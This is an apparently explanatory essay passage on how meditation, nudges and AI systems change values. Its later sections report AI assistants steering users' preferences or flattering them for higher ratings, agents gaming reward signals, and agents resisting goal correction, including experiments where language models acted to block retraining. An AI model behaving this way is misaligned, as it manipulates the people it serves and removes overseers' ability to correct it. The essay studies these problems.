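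Other meditators have found the change frightening. For *The varieties of contemplative experience*, Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues (2017) interviewed 60 Western Buddhists, 43 per cent of whom had practised for more than 10,000 hours. Three quarters described a change in their sense of self. For 53 per cent, the boundary between themselves and the world or other people had shifted. A quarter had lost the sense of being the one who acts, and a quarter had lost an even more basic sense of self, so that some felt they no longer existed.

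Some of the 60 welcomed these changes, but when all their difficulties with meditation are counted, 73 per cent reported moderate or severe impairment in some part of their lives, and 17 per cent needed hospital treatment. The researchers deliberately looked for people with difficulties, so the figures don't measure how common these difficulties are. Still, 60 per cent of the sample were meditation teachers, so experience does not always prevent such problems.

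### Depersonalization

Some of these accounts closely resemble depersonalization, a condition in which people feel detached from their own thoughts, feelings or body. One woman in Lindahl and Britton's paper forgot her name on a retreat. When people mentioned an ice cream they liked, she wondered how they could know what they liked or who they were. She described herself as "deeply wounded" in her sense of identity.

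It is hard to say what separates her experience from the one that felt like freedom. Distress alone doesn't distinguish them, because many Buddhists expect some frightening experiences as a normal part of the path, according to *Progress or Pathology?*, which draws on interviews with teachers and practitioners from the same project. How much of the sense of self changes may matter. No longer knowing what one likes is a larger change than seeing that a thought has no owner, and Lindahl and Britton found more impairment among people whose sense of self had changed more globally.

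Clear awareness may matter as well. A man whose hand and chest no longer felt like his own told the researchers that this was nothing like insight into selflessness, because he had no awareness of what was going on. The meditators in Nave's study were dissolving their boundaries on purpose and could describe the process step by step. Interpretation also plays a part, since a person who has read that selflessness is the goal, and has a teacher to confirm it, may welcome a feeling that would make someone else see a doctor.

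A Buddhist might explain the difference with Khemaka's two layers. On this account, a person with depersonalization has lost the feeling that her thoughts are hers but still longs for a self to own them, so its absence distresses her. The meditator has given up the longing too. This is plausible, but someone who does not believe in no-self could say that both people have lost something and that only the person with depersonalization is distressed by the loss.

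If the doctrine that there is no self is true, a depersonalized patient who feels that nobody owns her thoughts is right, however miserable the feeling makes her. Neither her misery nor a meditator's relief settles whether the doctrine is true.

### Conviction and truth

Meditators often feel certain that they have seen how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mysticism* calls this the noetic quality of such experiences, and quotes the philosopher Chris Letheby, who says they feel "more real than real". But meditators in different traditions become certain of different things. Followers of Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school, conclude that a person's true self is identical with the single reality behind everything. The Samkhya-Yoga tradition teaches that there are many separate transcendent souls. Both traditions agree with Buddhism that the everyday self is not what it seems,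 and this may be the best-supported part of what the three teach. They cannot all be right, though, because they disagree about whether anything lies behind the everyday self, and what it is.

Studies of psychedelic drugs suggest how such convictions can form. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after a ceremony at which they took a drug such as psilocybin or ayahuasca. The comparison over time included 122 of the 866 respondents. These participants moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards others, including the view that everything has some form of mind. The effect size was 0.33 after four weeks and 0.46 after six months, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Among people taking a psychedelic for the first time, it was 0.73 after six months.

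In a separate trial, 30 patients with depression took psilocybin and 29 took escitalopram, a standard antidepressant. Only the psilocybin group's beliefs changed in this way, which suggests that the drug contributed to the change. Other people seem to have contributed too. At the ceremonies, people's beliefs shifted more if they had felt emotionally in sync with the rest of the group, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they usually went along with their peers. Timmermann and colleagues do not try to judge which beliefs are true. Later evidence is mixed. *Commentary: On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a response to an article by Sjöstedt-Hughes, reports that a longitudinal study by Nayak and colleagues found little or no change in such beliefs.

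An experience can leave people more convinced of something without leading them all to the same belief. Many committed materialists moved towards dualism, the view that mind and body are separate, which fits better with a soul than with no-self. Nearly half the meditators whom Lindahl and colleagues interviewed also reported delusional, irrational or paranormal beliefs, including some they later rejected. *I was trying to save the world* takes its title from a conviction of this kind.

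Meditators may still be right about the self, since a person can come to a true belief in a crowd or under a drug. But the feeling of certainty adds little evidence, and Buddhist training gives a particular reason for caution. The scholar Steven Collins, whom Lindahl and Britton quote, says that meditators absorb the categories of Buddhist doctrine and come to see their experience through them. People who practise seeing their thoughts as ownerless will probably come to see them that way, whether or not the thoughts have an owner.

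If practice made the two lines look equal, this would be an improvement, because the ruler had already shown that they are equal. But someone whose eyesight had become too poor to see the arrowheads might also say that the lines looked equal, so we trust the ruler. Similarly, the case for no-self has to rest mainly on the argument about the aggregates and on what psychologists can learn about how the brain produces a sense of self. Meditators may contribute observations, for example that the feeling of owning a thought can vanish while the thought continues. That is good evidence that the feeling is not essential to thinking, but not that there is no thinker.

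A Buddhist could also offer a transition argument, since the absence of a self would explain why people who look for one keep failing to find it. The opponent can explain the same failure by saying that the observer is the wrong kind of thing to find by looking. Neither explanation is clearly better, so whether the meditator is right that nothing was lost depends on a philosophical question that her experience does not settle.

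### Śāntideva's argument for compassion

Buddhists say that the realization reduces concern for oneself and increases concern for others. The eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva gave the best-known argument for this in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a guide for people who vow to free all beings from suffering. He begins by asking why a person protects herself from future pain, since that pain does not hurt her now, any more than a stranger's does. If she answers that she will be the same person then, Śāntideva replies that this is false. If she answers that each sufferer should look after his own pain, he points out that a pain in the foot does not belong to the hand, yet the hand helps the foot.

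He then denies that suffering has an owner. He compares a series of mental states to a queue and a collection of aggregates to an army, and says that none of these is a single thing. If nobody owns a pain, a person cannot have a special reason to prevent some pains because they are hers. She has to prevent pain simply because it is painful, so she should try to prevent all of it.

Paul Williams objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that a pain cannot exist without someone who is in pain, because a pain is a state that somebody is in. If Śāntideva denies that the sufferer exists, he must also deny that there is any suffering, or anyone who could feel compassion for it. If he allows that persons exist in the everyday sense and denies only a lasting self, his argument fails, because people are still different from one another and a woman can care more about her own toothache because it is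 hers. Williams concluded that Śāntideva had destroyed the path he was recommending.

Siderits replied in 2000 by distinguishing conventional from ultimate reality. He thinks pains are ultimately real, while persons are only a useful way of grouping mental and physical events. Since the grouping is a matter of convenience, it cannot make one pain matter more than another. People may still look after their own future health first, for example by brushing their teeth, because each is usually in the best position to do so and there will be less pain overall if they do. A nurse looks after the patients on her own ward for much the same reason.

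The reply requires that pains can exist without a subject, and Williams's doubts about this are reasonable. It also assumes that people will still think pain is bad once they stop thinking of it as theirs. Śāntideva says that nobody disputes this. But someone who stops thinking of her future pain as specially hers could come to treat it as casually as she now treats a stranger's. This would be just as impartial as taking the stranger's pain as seriously as her own. The argument therefore depends on a value she brings to it, her dislike of suffering.

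### Which values survive

Suppose a mother takes up meditation and comes to believe that she has no self. Some of her values can stay the same. She still wants her son's earache to stop, since it hurts whether or not a self feels it. She can still keep a promise to her partner, because making a promise takes only people in the everyday sense, just as driving a chariot takes only a chariot in the everyday sense.

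Other values survive only if she reinterprets them. She used to save for her old age because the old woman she was providing for would be herself. Now she may save because a particular old woman will depend on her, as her son does. But if a stranger needs the money more, she has less reason than before to refuse him.

If the doctrine is right, she should drop any concern that made sense only if she had a lasting self. She might stop caring whether people remember her, or let go of a grudge because neither the man who insulted her nor the woman he insulted still exists as she had imagined. By her old values, she may welcome losing the grudge but regret losing the wish to be remembered.

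Her special love for her son is the hardest case. On Siderits's view, she may go on putting him first because children do better when someone puts them first. But before she began to meditate, she did not love him because it was a sensible way to share out childcare. If the realization turned her love into that, her earlier self would count it as a terrible loss. She could not answer that the boy never had a lasting self, because the boy she had loved, who was afraid of the dark and would not eat peas, was always going to change.

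## Changing another person's values, and AI systems that do so

The mother who takes up meditation sets out to change herself, but parents, teachers, advertisers and governments change other people's values, often without asking first. To show that a change was good for someone, they can appeal to the values she had before it or to the ones they gave her.

### Nudges

A nudge makes people more likely to choose an option without removing any others. For example, employers nudge their staff to save by enrolling them in a pension scheme and letting them opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), want nudges to help people choose what is best "as judged by themselves", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

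Pettigrew explains the test in *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a Cardiff University blog post. A nudge passes if the person would agree to it afterwards, given plenty of time to reflect, all the available information and no biases or muddled thinking. He imagines a canteen whose customers want to eat healthily but give in to chocolate. The manager lists the apples first, because people tend to favour whatever comes first. Pettigrew warns that many classic findings of this kind have failed to replicate, but if the nudge works, the manager has helped her customers pursue an aim they already had.

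Some nudges don't serve an aim the person already has. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three groups: people who have clear preferences and need help satisfying them, people who lack self-control, and people who would be content with the results of more than one nudge or whose later preferences depend on the nudge. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, thinks the problem is more general. Thaler and Sunstein rely on a person's "purified" preferences, but behavioural economists have found that people have no stable ranking of their options. If so, even the canteen's customers may have no settled preference for the manager to serve.

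The test is hardest to apply to life-changing choices. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that it gives no single answer in these cases, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think that asking which option gives people more welfare may settle some of them, despite serious doubts about whether the options can be compared.

Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges him into adopting a child when he would rather stay child-free. Afterwards he would value raising that child so much that he would approve of the nudge. He might approve even if the government had used subliminal messages or emotional blackmail. As Howard argued, approval that a nudge produces does not justify the nudge. Defenders of nudging promise to help people only with the means to their ends, but here the government has changed his ends.

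An obvious remedy is to require the person's approval before the change as well as after it. This rules out the adoption nudge, but it fails in cases like that of Bykvist's man, who would prefer marriage whether or not he married. Pettigrew's version is about parenthood. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman rates parenthood at 9 and a child-free life at 8, and would keep these ratings if she stayed child-free. If she became a parent, she would rate parenthood at 3 and a child-free life at 1. She would prefer parenthood both before and after, so a nudge towards it meets both requirements. But the nudge moves her from a life she would value at 8 to one she would value at 3.

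According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew repairs the test by basing it on his weighted average of a person's selves. If the present and later selves get equal weight, the child-free life scores 8 and parenthood scores 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6, so the nudge fails the test. It would pass only if her present self had more than five sixths of the weight. The repair deals with the example, but someone in government would have to choose the weights. It was already hard to say how the woman should set them for herself, and a government that wanted a higher birth rate would have a motive to set them in its own favour.

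### A duty not to interfere

Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when friends and relatives may try to prevent someone from making a transformative choice. In one of his cases, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to become a teacher, and his best friend Shireen wonders whether to stop him. She could point out that he has expensive tastes and would see less of his workmates. Akhlaghi replies that she cannot know how much this would matter to Siavash once he was a teacher, and that even if she did, favouring the interests of either the present or the future Siavash would be arbitrary.

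Akhlaghi therefore appeals to a right of the person now choosing to decide for herself whether to make a transformative choice and so find out who she will become. He calls it a right to revelatory autonomy, borrowing Paul's idea of revelation, and bases it on the value of helping to shape who one becomes. Other people have a corresponding duty not to interfere. This duty is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core preferences, so keeping her from university needs more justification than keeping her from her first cheeseburger. Other considerations can outweigh the duty. For example, people may stop a man who wants to go on a killing spree to discover who he would become.

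Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as a form of interference. The persuader can argue so early or so forcefully that the other person has no chance to think for herself. The persuader can also talk as if he knew what the new life would be like for her. For example, a mother may breach the duty not to interfere by telling her child-free friend that she doesn't know what she is missing. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi does allow some advice that a person has asked for, such as factual information.

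The killing spree is an easy case because the harm falls on other people. Akhlaghi also discusses someone who wants to cut off his own body below the waist, and says that friends may protect him from gratuitous harm. But to call the harm gratuitous, they have to judge how bad the result would be for him, and Akhlaghi denies that Shireen can make that kind of judgment about Siavash. Perhaps some outcomes are so bad that people can judge them without knowing what they are like. Shireen could then say the same about less extreme outcomes, and the dispute would again be about how good her evidence is.

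Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, also argue that Akhlaghi's account deals with ignorance no better than the accounts he rejects. They think the right cannot apply to many transformative choices and would apply to many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They still agree with him that interfering, even by argument, is justified much less often than people suppose.

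Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, also appeals to self-authorship to defend a right to refuse transformative experiences. A person who refuses one affirms the choices she has already made. The child-free woman could invoke this right against relatives who press her to have a child, without having to show that motherhood would be worse for her. Silver adds that many supposed demands of morality would involve a transformation, so meeting them would require giving up this right.

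### A model of preferences that an AI system can change

Engineers face a version of this problem when they build AI systems to do what people want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If engineers train the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

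Engineers often describe such a system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to another, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. Engineers look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. They normally assume that the reward function stays the same.

Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. Their model also tracks the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The total over H steps is

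Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1,

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t and aₜ is the system's action. Nobody can calculate this total without first deciding which θ to use. One might try to avoid the decision by making θ part of the state of the world and using a single reward function for everything. Carroll and colleagues answer that, on the most natural reading, this scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, which is already a choice of standpoint.

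Their main example is Bob, whom an AI system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his original outlook. The original Bob rates being left alone at 10 and exposure at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100 and exposure at 100. The table shows the totals over three steps, starting with the original Bob.

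| Preferences used for scoring | Leave Bob alone | Expose Bob every time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Moment to moment | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

The system should leave Bob alone if we judge by his initial preferences, but it should make him a conspiracy theorist if we judge by either of the other two standards. The initial standard looks better here only because Bob doesn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he did, a system that followed his initial preferences would keep him one, and would draw him back in if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

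A defender of moment-to-moment scoring might say that if Bob hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would rate exposure lower than −100. Over three steps, any rating below −170 would be enough to prevent it. But Bob the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own ratings, and the original Bob could lower his again. The sum is useful only if both sets of ratings are on the same scale, and Pettigrew also found it hard to establish a common scale for two selves of one person.

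Carroll and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but she will favour it once she has energy. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. If they are right, no formula that uses only these numbers can give the correct answer in both cases. The difference must lie in something the model omits, such as whether the person has come to see more clearly or has been misled.

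### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what it would mean for a system to serve someone whose preferences can change. They test the definitions on Bob, Diana, and a third case, Derek, which they adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. The table shows what a system would do under each definition if Bob starts as his original self and Diana starts tired.

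| Definition | Standpoint used | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Expose | Push until the last step | Nudge |
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Expose | Leave alone | Nudge |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
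| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave alone | Push | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One standpoint chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every standpoint the person could reach | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |

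Initial reward favours the earlier standpoint. It protects Bob but makes Derek miserable, since the system pursues his ambition long after he has lost it. Final reward favours the later standpoint, and Carroll and colleagues think it gives a system the most freedom to manipulate people. In Derek's case, the system pushes him into poetry, then stops in time for his ambition to return, and the ambitious Derek approves of what it did.

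Real-time and myopic reward both use the preferences the person has at the time. A system that uses real-time reward may accept low ratings at first to get higher ones later. Compared with leaving Bob alone, exposing him scores 110 points lower at the first step and 90 points higher at each later step, so its total is higher from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a permanent change between them. If the person's long-run average rating can be higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

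Planning less far ahead does not solve the problem. A myopic system would leave the original Bob alone, but it might serve clickbait, which gets clicks now and later makes people trust its recommendations less. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

The next two definitions use the path a person's preferences would have taken without the system. Under natural shifts reward, a system may still push Derek, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from changing that path at all. This is like Akhlaghi's duty of non-interference, except that nothing can outweigh it. It would prevent a therapy chatbot from helping someone whose outlook would not have improved otherwise.

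To use privileged reward, someone must still choose the standpoint, which is the hard part. Carroll and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to use the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster. Acting on even well-chosen preferences can lead a person to lose them, as happens with Derek's ambition.

Under ParetoUD, a system may act only if every reachable self would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one for which no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. A single dissenting self can block a change, so the tired Diana can veto her own exercise. ParetoUD may also permit too much. Pettigrew's woman prefers parenthood before and after the nudge, so ParetoUD would seem to allow a system to steer her into a life she would value at 3. A system using real-time reward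 would count the fall from 8 to 3 and, over enough steps, refuse to steer her.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every definition either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their examples are very simple, and they assume that the engineers already know all of a person's possible preferences. A recommender has to show people something, so it can also be hard to say what doing nothing would mean. The model does not let people directly rate a change from one set of preferences to another, so it would only indirectly represent Giang's wish to become more frivolous. Adding such ratings might help distinguish welcome influence from manipulation, though a system could try to change those ratings too.

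Some existing methods already resemble these definitions. Companies that train a recommender on clicks use something like real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers use something close to final reward, since a flattering answer can win over the person who then rates it. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences once and then serves them indefinitely. If the user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot might go on encouraging them.

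### Opinions, choices and values

Flattery by chatbots and clickbait from recommenders are both documented, and Carroll and colleagues point out that their model predicts both. But clicks and high ratings record only what people chose and which answers they approved of. Someone can click on a headline she despises, or enjoy a compliment, without any change in what she cares about.

The same caution applies to experiments on persuasion. Researchers can measure opinions by asking people how far they agree with a policy before and after they talk to a chatbot, or measure choices by recording whether people give money to a charity after the conversation. A large effect on either would be very important in politics or commerce, but it could come from new information, true or false, without any change in people's values.

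Carroll and colleagues' θ does not separate these possibilities, because it combines preferences with beliefs and passing moods. They acknowledge that it would be strange to say someone's reward function had changed when she had only learned a fact, but they doubt that engineers can reliably separate beliefs from preferences in practice.

Suppose Alice orders a burger after talking to her assistant. She may have come to believe that an occasional burger does little harm, given in to a craving, or stopped caring about her health. Researchers could not tell which from the order alone, but they could check her beliefs, correct any that were false, and ask her again a few weeks later when she was not hungry. If she then understood the risks and still did not care about her health, her values would probably have changed. To find out whether the assistant was responsible, they would also have to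 follow similar people who had never used it, since some of them would have stopped caring too.

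## AI systems whose goals were defined in an earlier world model

Alice's assistant may change what she values, but it also has a goal of its own, which can become unclear as it learns more about the world. Suppose its engineers gave it a model in which a person is either healthy or ill, and told it to keep Alice healthy. It later replaces those two states with dozens of others, such as having high blood pressure but no symptoms. None of them is simply "healthy", so the assistant has to work out what its goal now requires.

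De Blanc described this kind of ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new model may not include them at all. A believer who loses her faith can get by for a while on habit and feeling, but an agent that acts only on a utility function cannot, because the function assigns values only to states in the old model.

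### Carrying a utility function across

De Blanc's method is to ask which old states each new state might correspond to, and with what probability. The value of the new state is the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

U′(x) = Σ φ(s | x) · U(s)

Here x is the new state, U(s) is the value of the old state s, and φ(s | x) is the probability that x corresponds to s. Suppose the old model has two states, worth 10 and 0. If a new state corresponds to the first with probability 0.7 and to the second with probability 0.3, it is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

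De Blanc finds the probabilities by comparing how the two models behave. The method translates a state from the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total error.

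He tried this on an agent that models its world as a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it can detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which is worth 1, while the other places are worth 0. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to the same end of the old corridor and split the new middle place about equally between the two old middle places. The right end is still worth 1 and everything else 0, so the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. If the four old places had been worth 0, 2, 8 and 10, the new middle place would be worth about 5.

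### What the translation leaves out

This method builds in the earlier standpoint, because every new value is an average of old ones. If the best old state was worth 10, nothing the agent discovers can be worth more than 10. A woman who used the method to judge motherhood would value each part of it by its resemblance to something in her childless life.

When a goal is translated from an old world model into a new one, distinctions that exist only in the new model get no value of their own. Suppose a hospital's system has the goal of keeping patients alive, and its first model contains only living and dead patients. It then learns to distinguish unconscious patients who might wake from those who never will. If the translation matches both groups to "alive", they get the same value, and the system has no reason to treat them differently, even though the distinction may matter a great deal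 to the patients' families.

A finer model can also distinguish outcomes that the old values rank only roughly. Imagine a robot that tries to get as far as possible along a track, which it divides into ten positions worth 0 to 9. It then learns to tell a hundred positions apart. If the translation matches each block of ten to one old position, the robot will be indifferent between positions 70 and 79, although the point of its goal was to get further. A probabilistic translation can make the changes in value between blocks more gradual. The designers can also tell the robot to prefer translations in which values rise smoothly, but that preference is an additional value that was not part of the old utility function.

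Sometimes two translations fit equally well. Suppose a robot guards an original painting, worth 10, and a perfect copy, worth 0. The two look the same to its sensors and respond identically to everything it can do. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not the names of the states. Matching the original in the old model to the original in the new one therefore fits no better than matching it to the copy, which would make the robot protect the wrong painting. Even in the corridor, where some translations fitted better than others, the program settled on different ones from different starting points.

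The robot could avoid this mistake by keeping track of which painting it had been guarding. Scientists usually have this kind of information. Relativity, for instance, gives the old rule for adding velocities as an approximation at low speeds, so physicists did not have to guess how the old quantities related to the new ones.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one contributor thinks it is too early to look for specific algorithms while so many of the philosophical problems are unsolved. Another asks why de Blanc measures error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another and can change when the two are swapped. A different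 measure might select a different translation and so give the agent different values.

### Agents that never face the crisis

An agent can avoid the crisis by keeping its original model, but it then has to describe everything it observes in the old terms. The classical agent would have to explain quantum experiments by ever more complicated movements of atoms, and might predict badly as a result. Its utility function would still produce a result in every case, but the result might no longer have much to do with what its designers wanted.

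Designers could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings or a reward signal, neither of which depends on a theory of the world. De Blanc objects that a signal is only a proxy for the changes people want, and that the agent may learn to manipulate it. For example, a chess robot that tries to maximise its recorded number of wins can increase the number without playing.

Present-day language models raise a different difficulty because their developers train them on text and feedback instead of writing down a utility function over a list of states. To apply de Blanc's formula to such a model, someone would first have to work out what the model values and in what terms, and the model's behaviour may not fit any single utility function.

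Values in a learned system might also change without a crisis. Some researchers expect agents to replace many particular values with fewer, more general ones, which they call value systematization. Suppose an agent values the turning of a particular gear that drives a piston. It then learns that repairs replace the gear's material bit by bit, so there is no clear point at which the gear becomes a different one. The agent may come to value instead the turning of whichever gear drives the piston, which is easier to define.

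A sceptic can reply that learning more about a thing need not change how much one values it. A woman who learns that her friend is made of cells doesn't love him any differently. The agent's values may also be unchanged because it valued the gear's function all along and has only now noticed. The difference matters if someone replaces the gear. If the agent used to care about the original gear, it has lost something by its earlier standard, but it can't recognise the loss using its new, simpler value. Chemists were similarly unable to recognise a loss in their understanding once they stopped asking why metals are alike.

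### Protecting a goal and staying open to correction

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend, among other things, to protect their utility functions unless their designers counteract this. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books and an arsonist who tries to give it the goal of burning them. The change would be a disaster by the agent's present goal, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, much as Gandhi has a reason to refuse the murder pill. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists even the small change of being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

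Omohundro allowed for some unusual exceptions. An agent might delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and that it never expects to use. It might also give itself a visible desire for revenge to deter attackers. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a paperclip-making system that is ordered to care about ecosystems instead. It obeys because it calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing. In all these cases, the agent still uses its present goal to decide whether to change.

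An ontological crisis complicates the argument, because an agent cannot protect its goal just by refusing to alter it. The classical agent could keep its instruction about atoms unchanged and still not know what to do. It needs to translate the instruction into its new world model, and by Omohundro's reasoning it has an interest in controlling how that is done. If the designers later think it has translated badly, it may resist correction. In some experiments, language models have acted to prevent training from changing their values.

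*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent who drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gives the counterexample of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The work takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, but by then she no longer wants it blue. The critic argues that she was irrational on the first day, when she still had the goal and gave up a necessary means to it.

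Which of them is right depends on what Marian wants. If she wants the wall to be blue whatever she comes to want later, as Parfit once wanted to be a poet, she should press the button. If she wants it blue only for as long as she cares about it, she loses nothing by giving up the goal. The paper's defender accepts that AI systems may have goals of the first kind, and denies only that instrumental rationality alone guarantees that the systems will protect those goals. This is a modest conclusion, since people who build a system to make medicines or run a power station usually want results that do not depend on whether the system still has the goal.

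A system may also have several final goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the related argument for self-preservation has to hold for rich sets of goals, not just single goals. If designers gave an agent the goals of making paperclips and accepting their corrections, protecting both goals might mean letting the designers change the first.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, shows how an agent that is meant to learn its values can choose not to learn them. His agent thinks it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes and that it ought to cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. If it scores the results by its current values, which weight both goals equally, each cake or death is worth 0.5. Asking leads to one cake or three deaths with equal probability, for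 an expected score of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. Causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

The AI's mistake is to use the values it had before the answer to judge what it will do afterwards. If it instead scores each result by the values the answer would show to be correct, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it asks. But if it can predict that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth only 1, while staying uncertain and causing three deaths is still worth 1.5, so it again avoids the question.

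As a remedy, Armstrong outlines an agent that pursues one utility function until an approved change and another afterwards, and that gains nothing by blocking the change or bringing it about. Such an agent would not resist its programmers, but it would also have no reason to repair a broken channel for corrections. A participant in the discussion of the timing problem believes nobody has yet found a satisfactory formal description of an agent indifferent to changes in its goals.

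### Whose earlier standpoint

A person's earlier values are her own, but the hospital system's goal came from its designers. Its "earlier standpoint" could therefore mean either its utility function or what the designers were trying to achieve. The translated function assigns a value of 10 to each group of unconscious patients. But the designers may have written "alive" only because they had not thought about patients who would never wake. If the system showed them the distinction, they might value such a patient's survival at 2.

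De Blanc wants to carry goals across because people give goals to artificial agents in order to get things they want done. That reason favours asking the designers, and on that view the old function is an incomplete record of their wishes. But designers who answer after hearing about the discovery no longer speak from their earlier standpoint either. The discovery may have clarified what they always wanted or changed their minds, and they may disagree about which. The patients and their families also have a claim to be heard, and nobody asked them when the designers chose the goal.

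In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human oversight and correction, because imperfect training may have given a model mistaken values without the model being aware of it. It also asks them to resist people who try to unsettle their values through manipulation or persistent pressure. Whether a change of values is acceptable therefore depends largely on who makes it and how. This is a sensible precaution while nobody can reliably check a model's values, but it relies on the developer's own values being good enough to guide the correction.

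### Which parts of Paul's problem carry over

The part of Paul's argument about what an experience is like may not apply to AI systems, because they may not have experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI system could have them, but de Blanc's problem arises either way. His agent lacks a value for the new states because its utility function isn't defined for them, not because it can't imagine them.

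The part about changing preferences does apply. Like the child-free woman, an agent that expects its utility function to change has to decide whether to choose by its current function or its future one. Its designers have to make the same decision for it.

Unlike a prospective parent, the engineers can also copy the system, give only the copy the new world model, observe what it does, and delete the copy if they dislike the result. They can ask the original the same questions, so they don't have to rely on the copy's memory of what it was like before the change. They could also make many copies and give them the same evidence in different orders. If the copies ended up with different values, the evidence alone could not explain any one copy's values.

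Suppose the engineers give the original and the copy the same 100 decisions to make, and the two differ on 12. The engineers now know how the change will affect the system's behaviour on decisions like these, provided it doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. But judged by either system's values, the other got all 12 wrong. The engineers could look for a transition argument, for instance by checking whether the copy can explain failures that count as failures by the original's own standard. If it can't, they still have to decide which system's judgment to accept.

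### Language models whose answers drift

Researchers have measured how language models' stated views and goals shift during use. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task that filled their context (the text a model can draw on when it answers), and asked the questions again. In some tasks, another model spent up to ten rounds arguing with them or trying to persuade them about moral dilemmas and whether to answer potentially unsafe requests. In others, they read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched the same topics online, and answered 51 political survey questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

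| | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
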